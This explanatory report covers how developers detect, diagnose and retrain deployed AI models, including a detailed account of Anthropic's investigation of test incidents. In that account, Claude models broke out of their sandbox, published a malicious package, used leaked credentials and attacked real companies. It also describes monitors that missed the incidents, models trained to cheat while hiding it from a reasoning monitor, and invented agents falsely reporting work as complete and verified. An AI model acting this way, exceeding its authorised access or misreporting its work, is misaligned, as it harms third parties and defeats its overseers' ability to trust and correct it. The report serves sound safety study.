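# Retraining, constraining and repairing deployed AI models with different training histories

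## How deployed models differ and where each can be changed

A deployed AI model is one that people are using, whether through a chat website, inside a company's software or on their own computers. The best known are large language models, programs that continue a text and that developers train further to answer questions, write code and operate other software. Their behaviour depends mostly on their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When a deployed model misbehaves, its developer can retrain it, attach a small patch to it, restrict it from outside or take it out of service. A fix is any change meant to remove a known failure.

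Deployed models have different training histories, meaning the sequences of data, objectives and training stages that produced their weights. Developers keep older versions running beside the newest, customers order variants trained on their own data, and anyone can download a model whose weights are published (an open-weight model), alter it and release the result. Two models with different histories can show the same failure for different reasons. Even when a fix would work on another model, the people who have it may be unable to apply it because they do not control that model.

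### What each training stage can leave different

Training usually begins with pretraining. The developer chooses an architecture (the number and width of the model's layers) and a tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces called tokens. The weights start as random numbers. Software then runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the text, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ is the weights.

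Two separately pretrained models can differ in size, tokenizer, mix of training text and data cutoff date. Even if they differ only in their random starting weights, they end up with different trained weights, and a weight in one model generally has no counterpart at the same position in the other. A repair written as changes to particular weights therefore only makes sense for a model that has those weights.

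A pretrained model continues text and makes a poor assistant. All later training that shapes its behaviour is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which here consists of example requests and the replies the developer wants. The objective is still next-token prediction. Developers differ in who writes the examples, which requests the replies refuse, and how the replies describe finished work. If every example of a long task ends with a cheerful note that everything is done, the model will probably learn to add the note as well as to do the work. Many developers have an existing model write some of the examples. The new model can then learn the existing model's habits without containing any of its weights, and there may be no public record that this happened.

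Preference training comes next in most recipes. People, or a model standing in for them, compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic version the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score $r$ such that reply A beats reply B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$; the function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The developer then trains the language model to maximise

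$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which is the average score minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. (Some newer variants train on the comparisons directly and skip the reward model.) The judges' tastes end up in the weights. A judge with no time to check the work may well prefer a confident report of success to an honest account of a half-finished job. The penalty has a less obvious effect: because it holds each model near its own starting point, two models that go through identical comparisons still come out different.

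That optimisation is already a form of reinforcement learning, but the term now often refers to a further stage that uses tasks with checkable results. The model attempts a programming problem or an office task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use different tasks, tools and graders. Some may use a grader that reads only the model's closing summary and never inspects the files, which will reward false claims of success.

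After a model is released, other people can fine-tune it again, merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights, or quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Each resulting model is a derivative, and its lineage is the chain of models it came from.

### The layers around the weights

A deployed AI system includes instructions, filters, tools and access rules as well as the model's weights. Four parties can each change some of these: the developer that trained the model, the host whose computers run it (often the developer, sometimes a cloud company), the customer that builds a product on it, and the downloader who runs a private copy.

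Only the developer can change the weights of a closed model, though some developers let customers request fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open model can change its weights without asking the developer.

Instructions are text that the system places before the user's request. The developer writes some of it and the customer usually writes more. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for its customers, but it set 30 November 2026 as the end of that service and told customers to move the text into their own code, where any corrections must now be made. Hosts also decide which settings a customer can change. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed three settings, including temperature (which controls how random the choice of each token is), from the 21 October 2026 version of its programming interface. A request that includes any of the three returns an error.

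A filter is a separate classifier that can block a model's inputs or outputs. Whoever hosts the model runs the filter, so a developer that hosts its own model can add one without changing the weights, and someone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out. Tools let the model search the web, run code or write to a database. Customers connect most of the tools that matter to their business, and they decide whether the model can only read a record or also delete it.

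Access rules determine who may use which model for what. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in August 2026 the company opened two tiers of its Daybreak programme to approved computer-security defenders. The lower tier gives them general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for work like malware analysis. A model's retirement date can depend on its host. Anthropic's dates apply only on platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own schedules for the same Claude models. Sites that only store model files can also remove them. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reported that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face took down a modified version of the open model GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy. The removal stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies people already have.

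### Five deployments with the same failure

Take two invented developers, Alder and Birch, and five deployments.

- **Alder-2** is Alder's current model, which Alder hosts.
- **Alder-1** is the previous version. Alder still serves it, and so does a cloud company. Alder pretrained Alder-2 afresh, but had Alder-1 write some of its fine-tuning examples.
- **The insurer's fine-tune** is a variant of Alder-1 that an insurance company trained on its own letters through Alder's service. It runs on Alder's computers.
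- **The downloaded derivative** began as Alder-Open, a small open-weight model from Alder. A hobbyist fine-tuned it for database work, somebody else quantized the result, and a small firm runs that on its own server.
- **Birch-5** is Birch's hosted model, with Birch's own data, judges and graders behind it.

Each model is told to move 4,000 customer records to a new database, run the check that compares the old database with the new one, and report back. Each moves only some of the records, never runs the check, and reports that the migration is complete and verified. Alder learns of all five cases. The table shows which layers Alder can change in each.

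| Deployment | Weights | Instructions | Filters | Tools | Access rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-2 | Yes | Its own text; customers write the rest | Yes | Only those Alder runs | Yes |
| Alder-1 | Yes on its own servers; the cloud company must install any new copy | Its own text, on its own servers | On its own servers | Only those Alder runs | On its own servers |
| Insurer's fine-tune | Holds the files, but needs the insurer's data and consent to retrain well | Can add text to the insurer's | Yes | Only those Alder runs | Yes |
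| Downloaded derivative | No | No | No | No | No |
| Birch-5 | No | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the table means that Alder has the technical means to make the change, which overstates its position with Alder-1. Customers often stay on an old version because it does not change, and a retrained Alder-1 would be a different model under the same name. Real developers put dates in model names partly for this reason. OpenAI lists two dated versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, so "GPT-4o" does not refer to a single set of weights.

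Some OpenAI customers depend on their vendor much as the insurer depends on Alder. Under OpenAI's published schedule, existing customers can no longer create new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, but their existing fine-tunes keep running until the base model shuts down. A customer could therefore go on using a flawed fine-tune for months without being able to train a corrected one through the self-serve service.

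For the downloaded derivative, Alder can publish a better Alder-Open and a warning, but the fix will reach the derivative only if the hobbyist, the quantizer and the firm each redo their part. Fine-tuning may also have weakened some of Alder's safety training. For Birch-5, Alder can write to Birch about the problem. The five models show the same symptom but may not share a cause. A lax grader could have produced it in Alder-2, while training on letters that all end with "this matter is now resolved" could have produced it in the insurer's variant.

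### How many models there are

Developers' model lists for customers show that they host many versions at once. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic listed 25 Claude models, of which 16 were active, two were deprecated (still available but due to be retired) and seven were retired. The active models included five versions of Claude Opus. OpenAI listed 34 entries, including speech and image models, that were due to shut down between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was due to run until 14 January 2027 even though OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra (on 17 November 2026, according to the third-party tracker endoflife.date). A developer that finds a failure in its newest model therefore typically has several older ones to check as well.

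Published models are far more numerous. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in late October 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the fullest map of how such models descend from one another. It covers an earlier snapshot of 1.86 million models and relies on the parent model that uploaders record for each derivative. With merges excluded, so that every fine-tune has one parent, the snapshot contains 191,072 links between a parent and its fine-tune. In 40,922 of these, or roughly one in five, the parent was itself a fine-tune. About 6% of the fine-tunes had a great-grandparent, and a few lineages ran to nearly 40 generations.

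IBM's Granite 3.1 family, one of their examples, had 147 models over five generations. IBM's base model had eighteen direct children, thirteen quantized copies and five fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants. If IBM corrected the base model, none of the 146 derivatives would change unless somebody rebuilt them.

Derived models tend to be less well documented than their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the document that describes a model and its training, was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. There is often little written about how a distant derivative was trained. The same study found that siblings were more alike than parent and child, but it compared the text of labels such as licence, language and task, so the result does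 not show whether the models' weights or failures are alike. The study's map of model families also includes only recorded links, so it treats two sizes of Qwen1.5 as unrelated families even though Alibaba released both.

Most of these millions of models get little use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million then available but only 2.4% of downloads. A sample of 2,875 popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face (2026) gives the same percentage for just 200 models, apparently misreading that sample, which took the top 200 from each week.) Most new derivatives also come from one model family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) put Qwen's share at 69% in February 2026, against 11% for Meta's Llama. A failure in a Qwen base model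 could therefore appear in many derived models.

The number of places varies by source. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. By August, its figure was 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba told reporters the same month that there were more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Different counting rules probably explain most of the gap. Lambert and Brand, for instance, require a declared parent and more than five downloads, and they exclude files that only repackage a model for home computers.

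Those repackaged files still matter for repair because many people run them. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize and adapt other developers' models. In October, Hugging Face listed 1.38 million downloads for one quantized copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 117,000 for DeepSeek's own upload. Download counts can overstate use, because automated software fetches the same small models repeatedly. They can also understate it, because, as Lambert and Brand point out, a company can download a model once and serve it from its own machines to any number of users. The developer of an open model therefore cannot list the places that would need a fix.

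## Finding a failure in use and working out its cause

The example of the five migrations assumed that Alder already knew about all of them. A developer normally has to find such sessions among millions of ordinary ones, and a false report of success is hard to spot because it reads just like a true one. After finding one, the developer still has to work out why it happened, and the model's own explanation may be wrong.

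### From a session to a confirmed failure

Suppose Alder-2 has just told a customer that it moved and verified all 4,000 records. Alder's servers log the session unless the customer's contract forbids storing it, in which case the investigation can't continue. A useful log contains the customer's request, any standing instructions, the model's written reasoning, each tool call with its result, the final message, and the exact model version and settings. Without the version, nobody can rerun the same weights later.

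A quick first scan can run a keyword rule or a small classifier over every log. For this failure, Alder might flag any session whose final message contains "verified" when no call to the comparison tool came before it. The rule takes almost no compute per session but makes many mistakes. It flags sessions in which customers ran the check themselves, and it misses sessions in which the model wrote "all good" instead.

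A larger language model then reviews the flagged sessions. It follows written instructions on what counts as a failure, compares the tool results with the final claim, and gives a verdict with reasons. This takes far more compute per session than the first scan, so only flagged sessions are reviewed.

People read the remaining logs. A log shows what the model did and wrote, but it can't confirm that the records reached the customer's new database, so they can look outside it, for instance by asking the customer to count the rows. They also judge how serious the failure is and whether to search older logs for similar failures.

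### The arithmetic of rare failures

Serious failures are usually rare, so even a good monitor can flag far more harmless sessions than real failures. Suppose 100 out of 100 million sessions contain a failure. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions will flag 90 failures and about 100,000 harmless sessions. Fewer than one in a thousand of its flags will be real.

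In general, if $p$ is the failure rate, $c$ the share of failures that the monitor catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

When $p$ is much smaller than $f$, the share of flags that are real is close to $pc/f$. Halving the false-alarm rate then doubles that share, while catching every failure instead of 90% of them raises it by only a ninth.

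A second stage that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently keeps 81 of the 90 real cases and only about 100 of the 100,000 false ones. Staff can read the remaining 181 or so sessions, about 45% of which will be real failures. Together, the two stages miss 19 failures.

That result depends mostly on the two stages making independent errors, which they often don't, because both read the same log. If one in ten of the first stage's false alarms comes from a customer who ran the check on another machine, the log in those cases will look damning to any reader. About 10,000 false flags will then survive the second stage, and fewer than 1% of the remaining flags will be real.

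Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing before release. If a model fails each test with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so $n$ clean tests leave a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. It takes about 300 clean tests to bring the bound down to 1%, and about three million to bring it down to one in a million. The bound applies only to sessions like those tested, so if no test included a migration that breaks halfway, it doesn't cover the failure rate in such migrations.

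### Anthropic's search for four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company searched its own logs and tried to explain what it found. The incidents happened in tests rather than in customer use, but two of the models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, were production models.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*. The models also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the released products, as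 is usual in tests of hacking ability.

Anthropic began searching its transcripts after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It used an agentic search, in which a model decides where to look, to go through about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, staff collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, came across a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had left out. They found a fourth incident in them, from January. The search missed this incident because it never read those transcripts, not because a monitor misjudged them, and a catch rate of 90% applies only to the sessions that a monitor reads.

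Anthropic then widened the pool to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed all the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Finding all four known cases is weak evidence about the scan's catch rate, since a scan that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the staff knew what the four cases looked like when they designed the scan.

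In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a certain Python package, and that nobody had registered the package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent most of the session getting a PyPI account, then published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security vendor's database.

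Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target and attacked a real company with a nearly identical name, downloading user records and deleting an account. It did much the same in four separate runs. An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then broke into a stranger's system nearby, and stopped when it recognised a real company. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command to quit didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

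In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that interpretation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue) and recklessness (continuing a task even when that could do harm).

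### How to ask why a model did something

The obvious way to look for the cause is to read the reasoning that the model wrote between its actions. Mythos 5 remarked that PyPI's defences against bots looked like the real internet. One action later, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, and then concluded that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. The written reasoning shows when the argument changed, but it can't show whether the argument caused the model's actions, and models don't write down everything that affects them.

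To check the reasoning, Anthropic therefore showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies labelled 79% of the results as real, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions during the incident. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something in the preceding hours of work had kept it from doing so.

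Investigators can also stop a transcript partway and ask the model a question. Just after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. By action 250 of about 1,880, this had dropped to around 15%. The answers depend heavily on how the question is put. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had authorisation to access the real company's system. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

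That last result may not be a real confession, because a model might confess in response to a pointed question whatever it had done. Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, raised this objection in November, when users were accusing Claude of sabotaging their work. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, he argued that questioning the model proves nothing, because it nearly always apologises after a failed session, even for a correct decision.

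Interpretability tools avoid relying on self-reports by examining a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. Anthropic used one tool that describes activations in a paragraph of text and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually precede a given word. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the first tool gave a signal that the surroundings were real. But the descriptions can be invented, and some have an innocent explanation. For example, a model writing out reasons to continue will produce activations about building a case for continuing. Anthropic treats these results as only weak support.

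In resampling, investigators cut the transcript at a chosen point, change one piece of evidence, let the model continue many times, and count how often it still takes the harmful action. If the count differs between runs with and without the change, the action depended on that evidence, and investigators don't have to rely on the model's explanation. The method has three weaknesses. Another model has to invent the tool results for any run longer than one turn. The unedited part of the transcript already contains bad behaviour, which the model may simply continue. Finally, a language model does the counting, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

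### Similar incidents, different causes

More evidence that the target was a real company made little difference, as expected, because Opus 4.7 had already described it as one in its reasoning. The model engaged the target in about 69% of resampled runs with the original evidence, and in 67% when a registration record was added showing that the business was several years old. A banner on the company's system prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was passive browsing. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had assumed it was allowed in because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched.

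Mythos 5 reacted differently to clues that the internet was real. Adding them just before it committed to its plan raised the share of runs in which it described the internet as real in its reasoning from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) stayed at about 45%. The only edit that completely stopped the upload by the original route was a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

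The internal research model fell somewhere between the two. Its decision to stop was lucky. When investigators replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. That rate rose to 100% when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and fell to zero when they replaced the company's name with an obviously fictitious one. When told that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

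A developer that had seen only the outcomes might have treated these incidents as the same problem and looked for one fix. Clearer signs of who had given permission might have helped with Opus 4.7, but clearer signs of what was real would not have. A working way to quit would probably have prevented the research model's incident.

All three models became less likely to follow a reminder after they had taken a few more turns. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. The other two models showed the same pattern. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a single instruction seems like weak protection, although the experiment doesn't show whether a rule given at the start, before the model had done anything wrong, would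 have worked better.

Alder could use resampling to investigate its migrations. It would take Alder-2's log up to the final report, insert a tool result showing that 1,200 records failed to copy, and count how often the model still reports the migration as "complete". If it no longer does, it had probably failed to check whether the records copied. If it still reports success despite the evidence in its log, a lax grader in training becomes a more likely cause. Alder could then run the insurer's fine-tune and its parent, Alder-1, from the same point in the insurer's log. If only the fine-tune claims success, the insurer's letters become a more likely cause.

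Running several models from the same point in a transcript takes some care. When Anthropic ran nine models on the incident transcripts, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time from the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never from the research model's transcript, where it did worse than some much older models. Ranking the models on one transcript would have been badly misleading about their behavior on the other. All but one of the models were also continuing another model's actions.

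### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran its existing monitors over the first three incidents to see what they would have done.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers on released models | Would block | Would block | Would block |
| Auto mode in Claude Code (share of actions it would deny) | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor that reads logs afterwards | Would probably miss it; flags about 1% of actions | Would catch it; flags about 50% of actions | Would catch it, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

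The first row makes the classifiers look more effective than they are. They fire within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe a hacking exercise, and they would also flag a test in which nothing went wrong. The company switches them off for such tests because they flag so many. Auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, had instructions to allow intended capture-the-flag activity, and the research model's session looked unusually like a normal exercise. Anthropic says that new blocking monitors, built since then to catch attempts to leave a sandbox, reliably detect all of this behaviour, but their builders already knew what to look for.

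The offline monitor, an Opus 4.8 model with written instructions followed by a second filter, is the closest to the stages described earlier. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly included the claim that nothing was real, which led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%. With the research model, the reasoning revealed the incident, and the monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls or their results. So a developer can't rely on always including the reasoning or always leaving it out. It could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate anything that either version flags, though this could produce up to twice as many false alarms.

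### Looking for the cause in training

Resampling can show which evidence an action depended on, but not how the model came to behave that way. To investigate that, Anthropic compared models and searched its training records, and it found no single root cause.

The comparison used simulated exercises modelled on the incidents. An automated auditor played the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. A model could solve one set of exercises only by going outside the permitted systems, and could finish the coding tasks in another set only by probing the edge of its sandbox.

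| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag runs | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The headline comparison is between Mythos 5, at about 80%, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, at about 30%. With 150 runs for a model, the margin of error on a figure near 30% is about seven percentage points either way, so the drop from Mythos 5 is real and the gap between the two newer models means nothing. The older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower than either of them, which makes Mythos 5 look like an outlier and not like the last of a bad old generation. The sandbox figures do fall in the newest models. (The text of the post calls Mythos 5 the most likely to attempt an escape, but its own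 chart gives Sonnet 4.6 a higher rate.)

It is unclear how far these rates apply to real use. In these tests, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The investigators can't tell how much of the 30% comes from correctly guessing that the environment was fake and how much comes from the same bias that Mythos 5 showed on the real internet.

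Biased reasoning does not explain the ranking by itself either. A separate test scores biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 averaged slightly worse than Mythos 5 but did severe harm far less often in the exercises. Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

In the training records, a classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late, so training was not obviously rewarding it. But early in training, in certain computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 was far more prone than the other models to excuse a risky act on the grounds that the website was fake. Flaws in some of these tasks had made the intended solution unavailable. The websites really were fake, which may have taught the model to assume it was in a simulation whenever it was unsure.

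The best causal evidence comes from a choice Anthropic made before releasing Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model, one with early versions of tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish, and one without them because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. The version without the tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable, and the company released it. Investigators later took a checkpoint from midway through training, with an average biased-reasoning score of about 5.2, and continued training it with a wider set of these tasks. Its score fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake and a likely contributor to the problem. The two runs share a starting point, so comparing them gives much stronger evidence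 than comparing whole models. However, the scores come from simulated scenarios and can't show that keeping the tasks would have prevented the PyPI incident.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own models, and those models did much of the grading. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its reading, and METR agreed to investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported that the terms gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. METR's other autumn publications on Anthropic are separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied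 solely on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. A METR report of 5 November concerns how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that it is separate from the investigation.

METR (2026) anticipated part of the problem in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Opus 4.6 and doubted that the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. METR cited minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and the risk that a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

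### Why reading the reasoning works on some models and not others

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides the usefulness of this reasoning to a monitor into legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A language model graded both, and several frontier models scored high on difficult benchmarks. The measure is intended to assess default behaviour, not to test whether a model can hide its reasoning when it has cause to.

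The scores depend partly on training history. Training shapes the reasoning to help produce high-reward outputs, which doesn't require keeping details that only a monitor would need. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of some common training pressures in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which developers do to save money, and graded the results with a version of the same two-part score, from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 steps. On a broader exam, it fell only from 3.96 to 3.87.

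Those losses are small, but training against a monitor does far more damage. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to write programs that passed the tests it could see while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. The trained model cheated in 86% of cases, writing programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating programs and 2.9% of the others, so a flagged program was less likely to be cheating than an unflagged one.

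To repair this, they gave the model a reward for reasoning that carries information about its output. For one request the model writes $n$ pairs of reasoning and output, and pair $i$ earns

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{q_{ii}}{(q_{i1} + q_{i2} + \dots + q_{in})/n},$$

where $q_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after reading reasoning $k$, and $L_i$ is the length of output $i$. The top of the fraction measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the bottom how likely it is after the reasoning from all $n$ attempts, on average. If the reasoning is empty boilerplate, swapping it changes nothing and the reward is zero. Training concentrates on the least informative cases. A penalty also limits changes in which output follows from a given piece of reasoning, because otherwise the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code.

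With the penalty, the monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheats, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%. Without the penalty, it caught 55%, but the false alarm rate rose to 20%. By the earlier formula, a flag multiplies the odds of a real failure by almost ten with the penalty and by less than three without it. The repaired model also cheated less, in 27% of cases, so the training partly exposed the bad behaviour and partly replaced it. The monitor is still poor, because it misses more than 60% of cheats. The result also comes from one small model on one kind of task, and it varied widely between training runs.

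Production models may face similar pressures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August risk report, the blogger thezvi devotes a section to written reasoning being exposed to grading pressure during training. Model size may matter as well. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, whatever their post-training. If that holds, Alder-Open's reasoning would be a worse guide to its behaviour than Alder-2's even if Alder had trained both in the same way. A developer would need to measure a monitor's catch rate separately for each model.

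### Noticing that a hosted model has changed

All this assumes that investigators know which model they are examining. A host that serves a model through a programming interface can swap in a quantized copy to save money, add an instruction or send some requests to another version, and the customer sees only the replies. Changes also happen by mistake. When the complaints about sabotage spread in November, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team denied that the company degrades answers about AI research as it serves them. The one exception he mentioned was an error during the first two days of Fable 5, which the company had quickly fixed, RBC-Ukraine reported.

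Comparing one old reply with one new reply proves little, because a model chooses its tokens partly at random and an unchanged model will also vary. The customer has to compare distributions. Statisticians call this a two-sample test, and its application to language models goes by the name of model equality testing. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the interface and to a reference copy, and then measures how alike the replies are with some function $k$, such as the share of positions at which two replies have the same character. A common statistic is

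$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are replies from the interface and $b$ and $b'$ are replies from the reference. If both come from the same distribution, replies are as similar across the two groups as within them, and the true value is zero. To find out whether a measured gap could be luck, the customer pools the replies, splits them at random a thousand times and recalculates. A real gap larger than 95% of the random ones is significant at the 5% level.

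A customer can check a served open-weight model against the published weights, but to check a closed model the customer needs replies saved from an earlier date. Alder has its own weights, so it can test whether the cloud company is serving Alder-1 before spending weeks diagnosing a failure there.

The test can detect ordinary changes with a manageable number of samples. If a model used to answer "yes" to some question 90% of the time and now does so 80% of the time, comparing about 200 replies from each version will detect the change four times out of five. The test is impractical for rare failures, because detecting a rise from one in a million to two in a million equally reliably takes more than 20 million replies from each version. It can therefore show that something has changed, but not whether the failure that matters has become more common. It also can't identify what changed, because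 new default settings would trigger it as well as new weights. A customer who runs it daily at the 5% significance level should also expect about 18 false alarms a year.

### Copies outside any developer's view

The downloaded derivative of Alder-Open passes through none of these stages. Alder has no log to scan and doesn't know how many sessions took place. Without that number, $n$, it can't calculate $3/n$, so an absence of complaints means little. Any complaints come from people who noticed the failure, and an unfinished migration is easy to miss when it is reported as successful.

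If the firm discovers the missing records and writes to Alder, Alder will need the transcript, the firm's instructions and settings, and the exact quantized file to resample the session, since the original Alder-Open may not fail in the same way. The firm may not have kept any logs, and the hobbyist may have left no record of the training data. Alder can download popular derivatives and test on its own machines how they respond to its prompts, but it won't learn what the firm's copy did with the firm's database unless the firm tells it.

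## Retraining the model to remove a failure

Suppose resampling suggests that a lax grader in training probably caused Alder-2's false reports. Alder can train the model further to correct this. Retraining changes the weights, so every copy of the new model has the correction and customers don't have to keep an instruction in place. But Alder-2 uses the same weights for everything else it does, so retraining can damage other behaviour. It can also merely hide the failure from the tests.

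### Building the training set

Alder first gathers the sessions it has confirmed as failures and keeps everything before the false report in each one as a prompt. It probably has too few of these sessions, so it adds variants, such as a file transfer that stalls or a check that runs and finds errors. It also needs matching sessions in which the migration did finish, because if every training example ended with bad news, the model could learn to report every job as unfinished.

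Each prompt then needs a better reply. Staff can write it, or Alder can sample several replies from the model and keep those that pass a rule, such as reporting the same number of copied records as the log. Alder keeps some kinds of variant out of training and uses them as a held-out test of whether the fix works beyond the cases used to make it.

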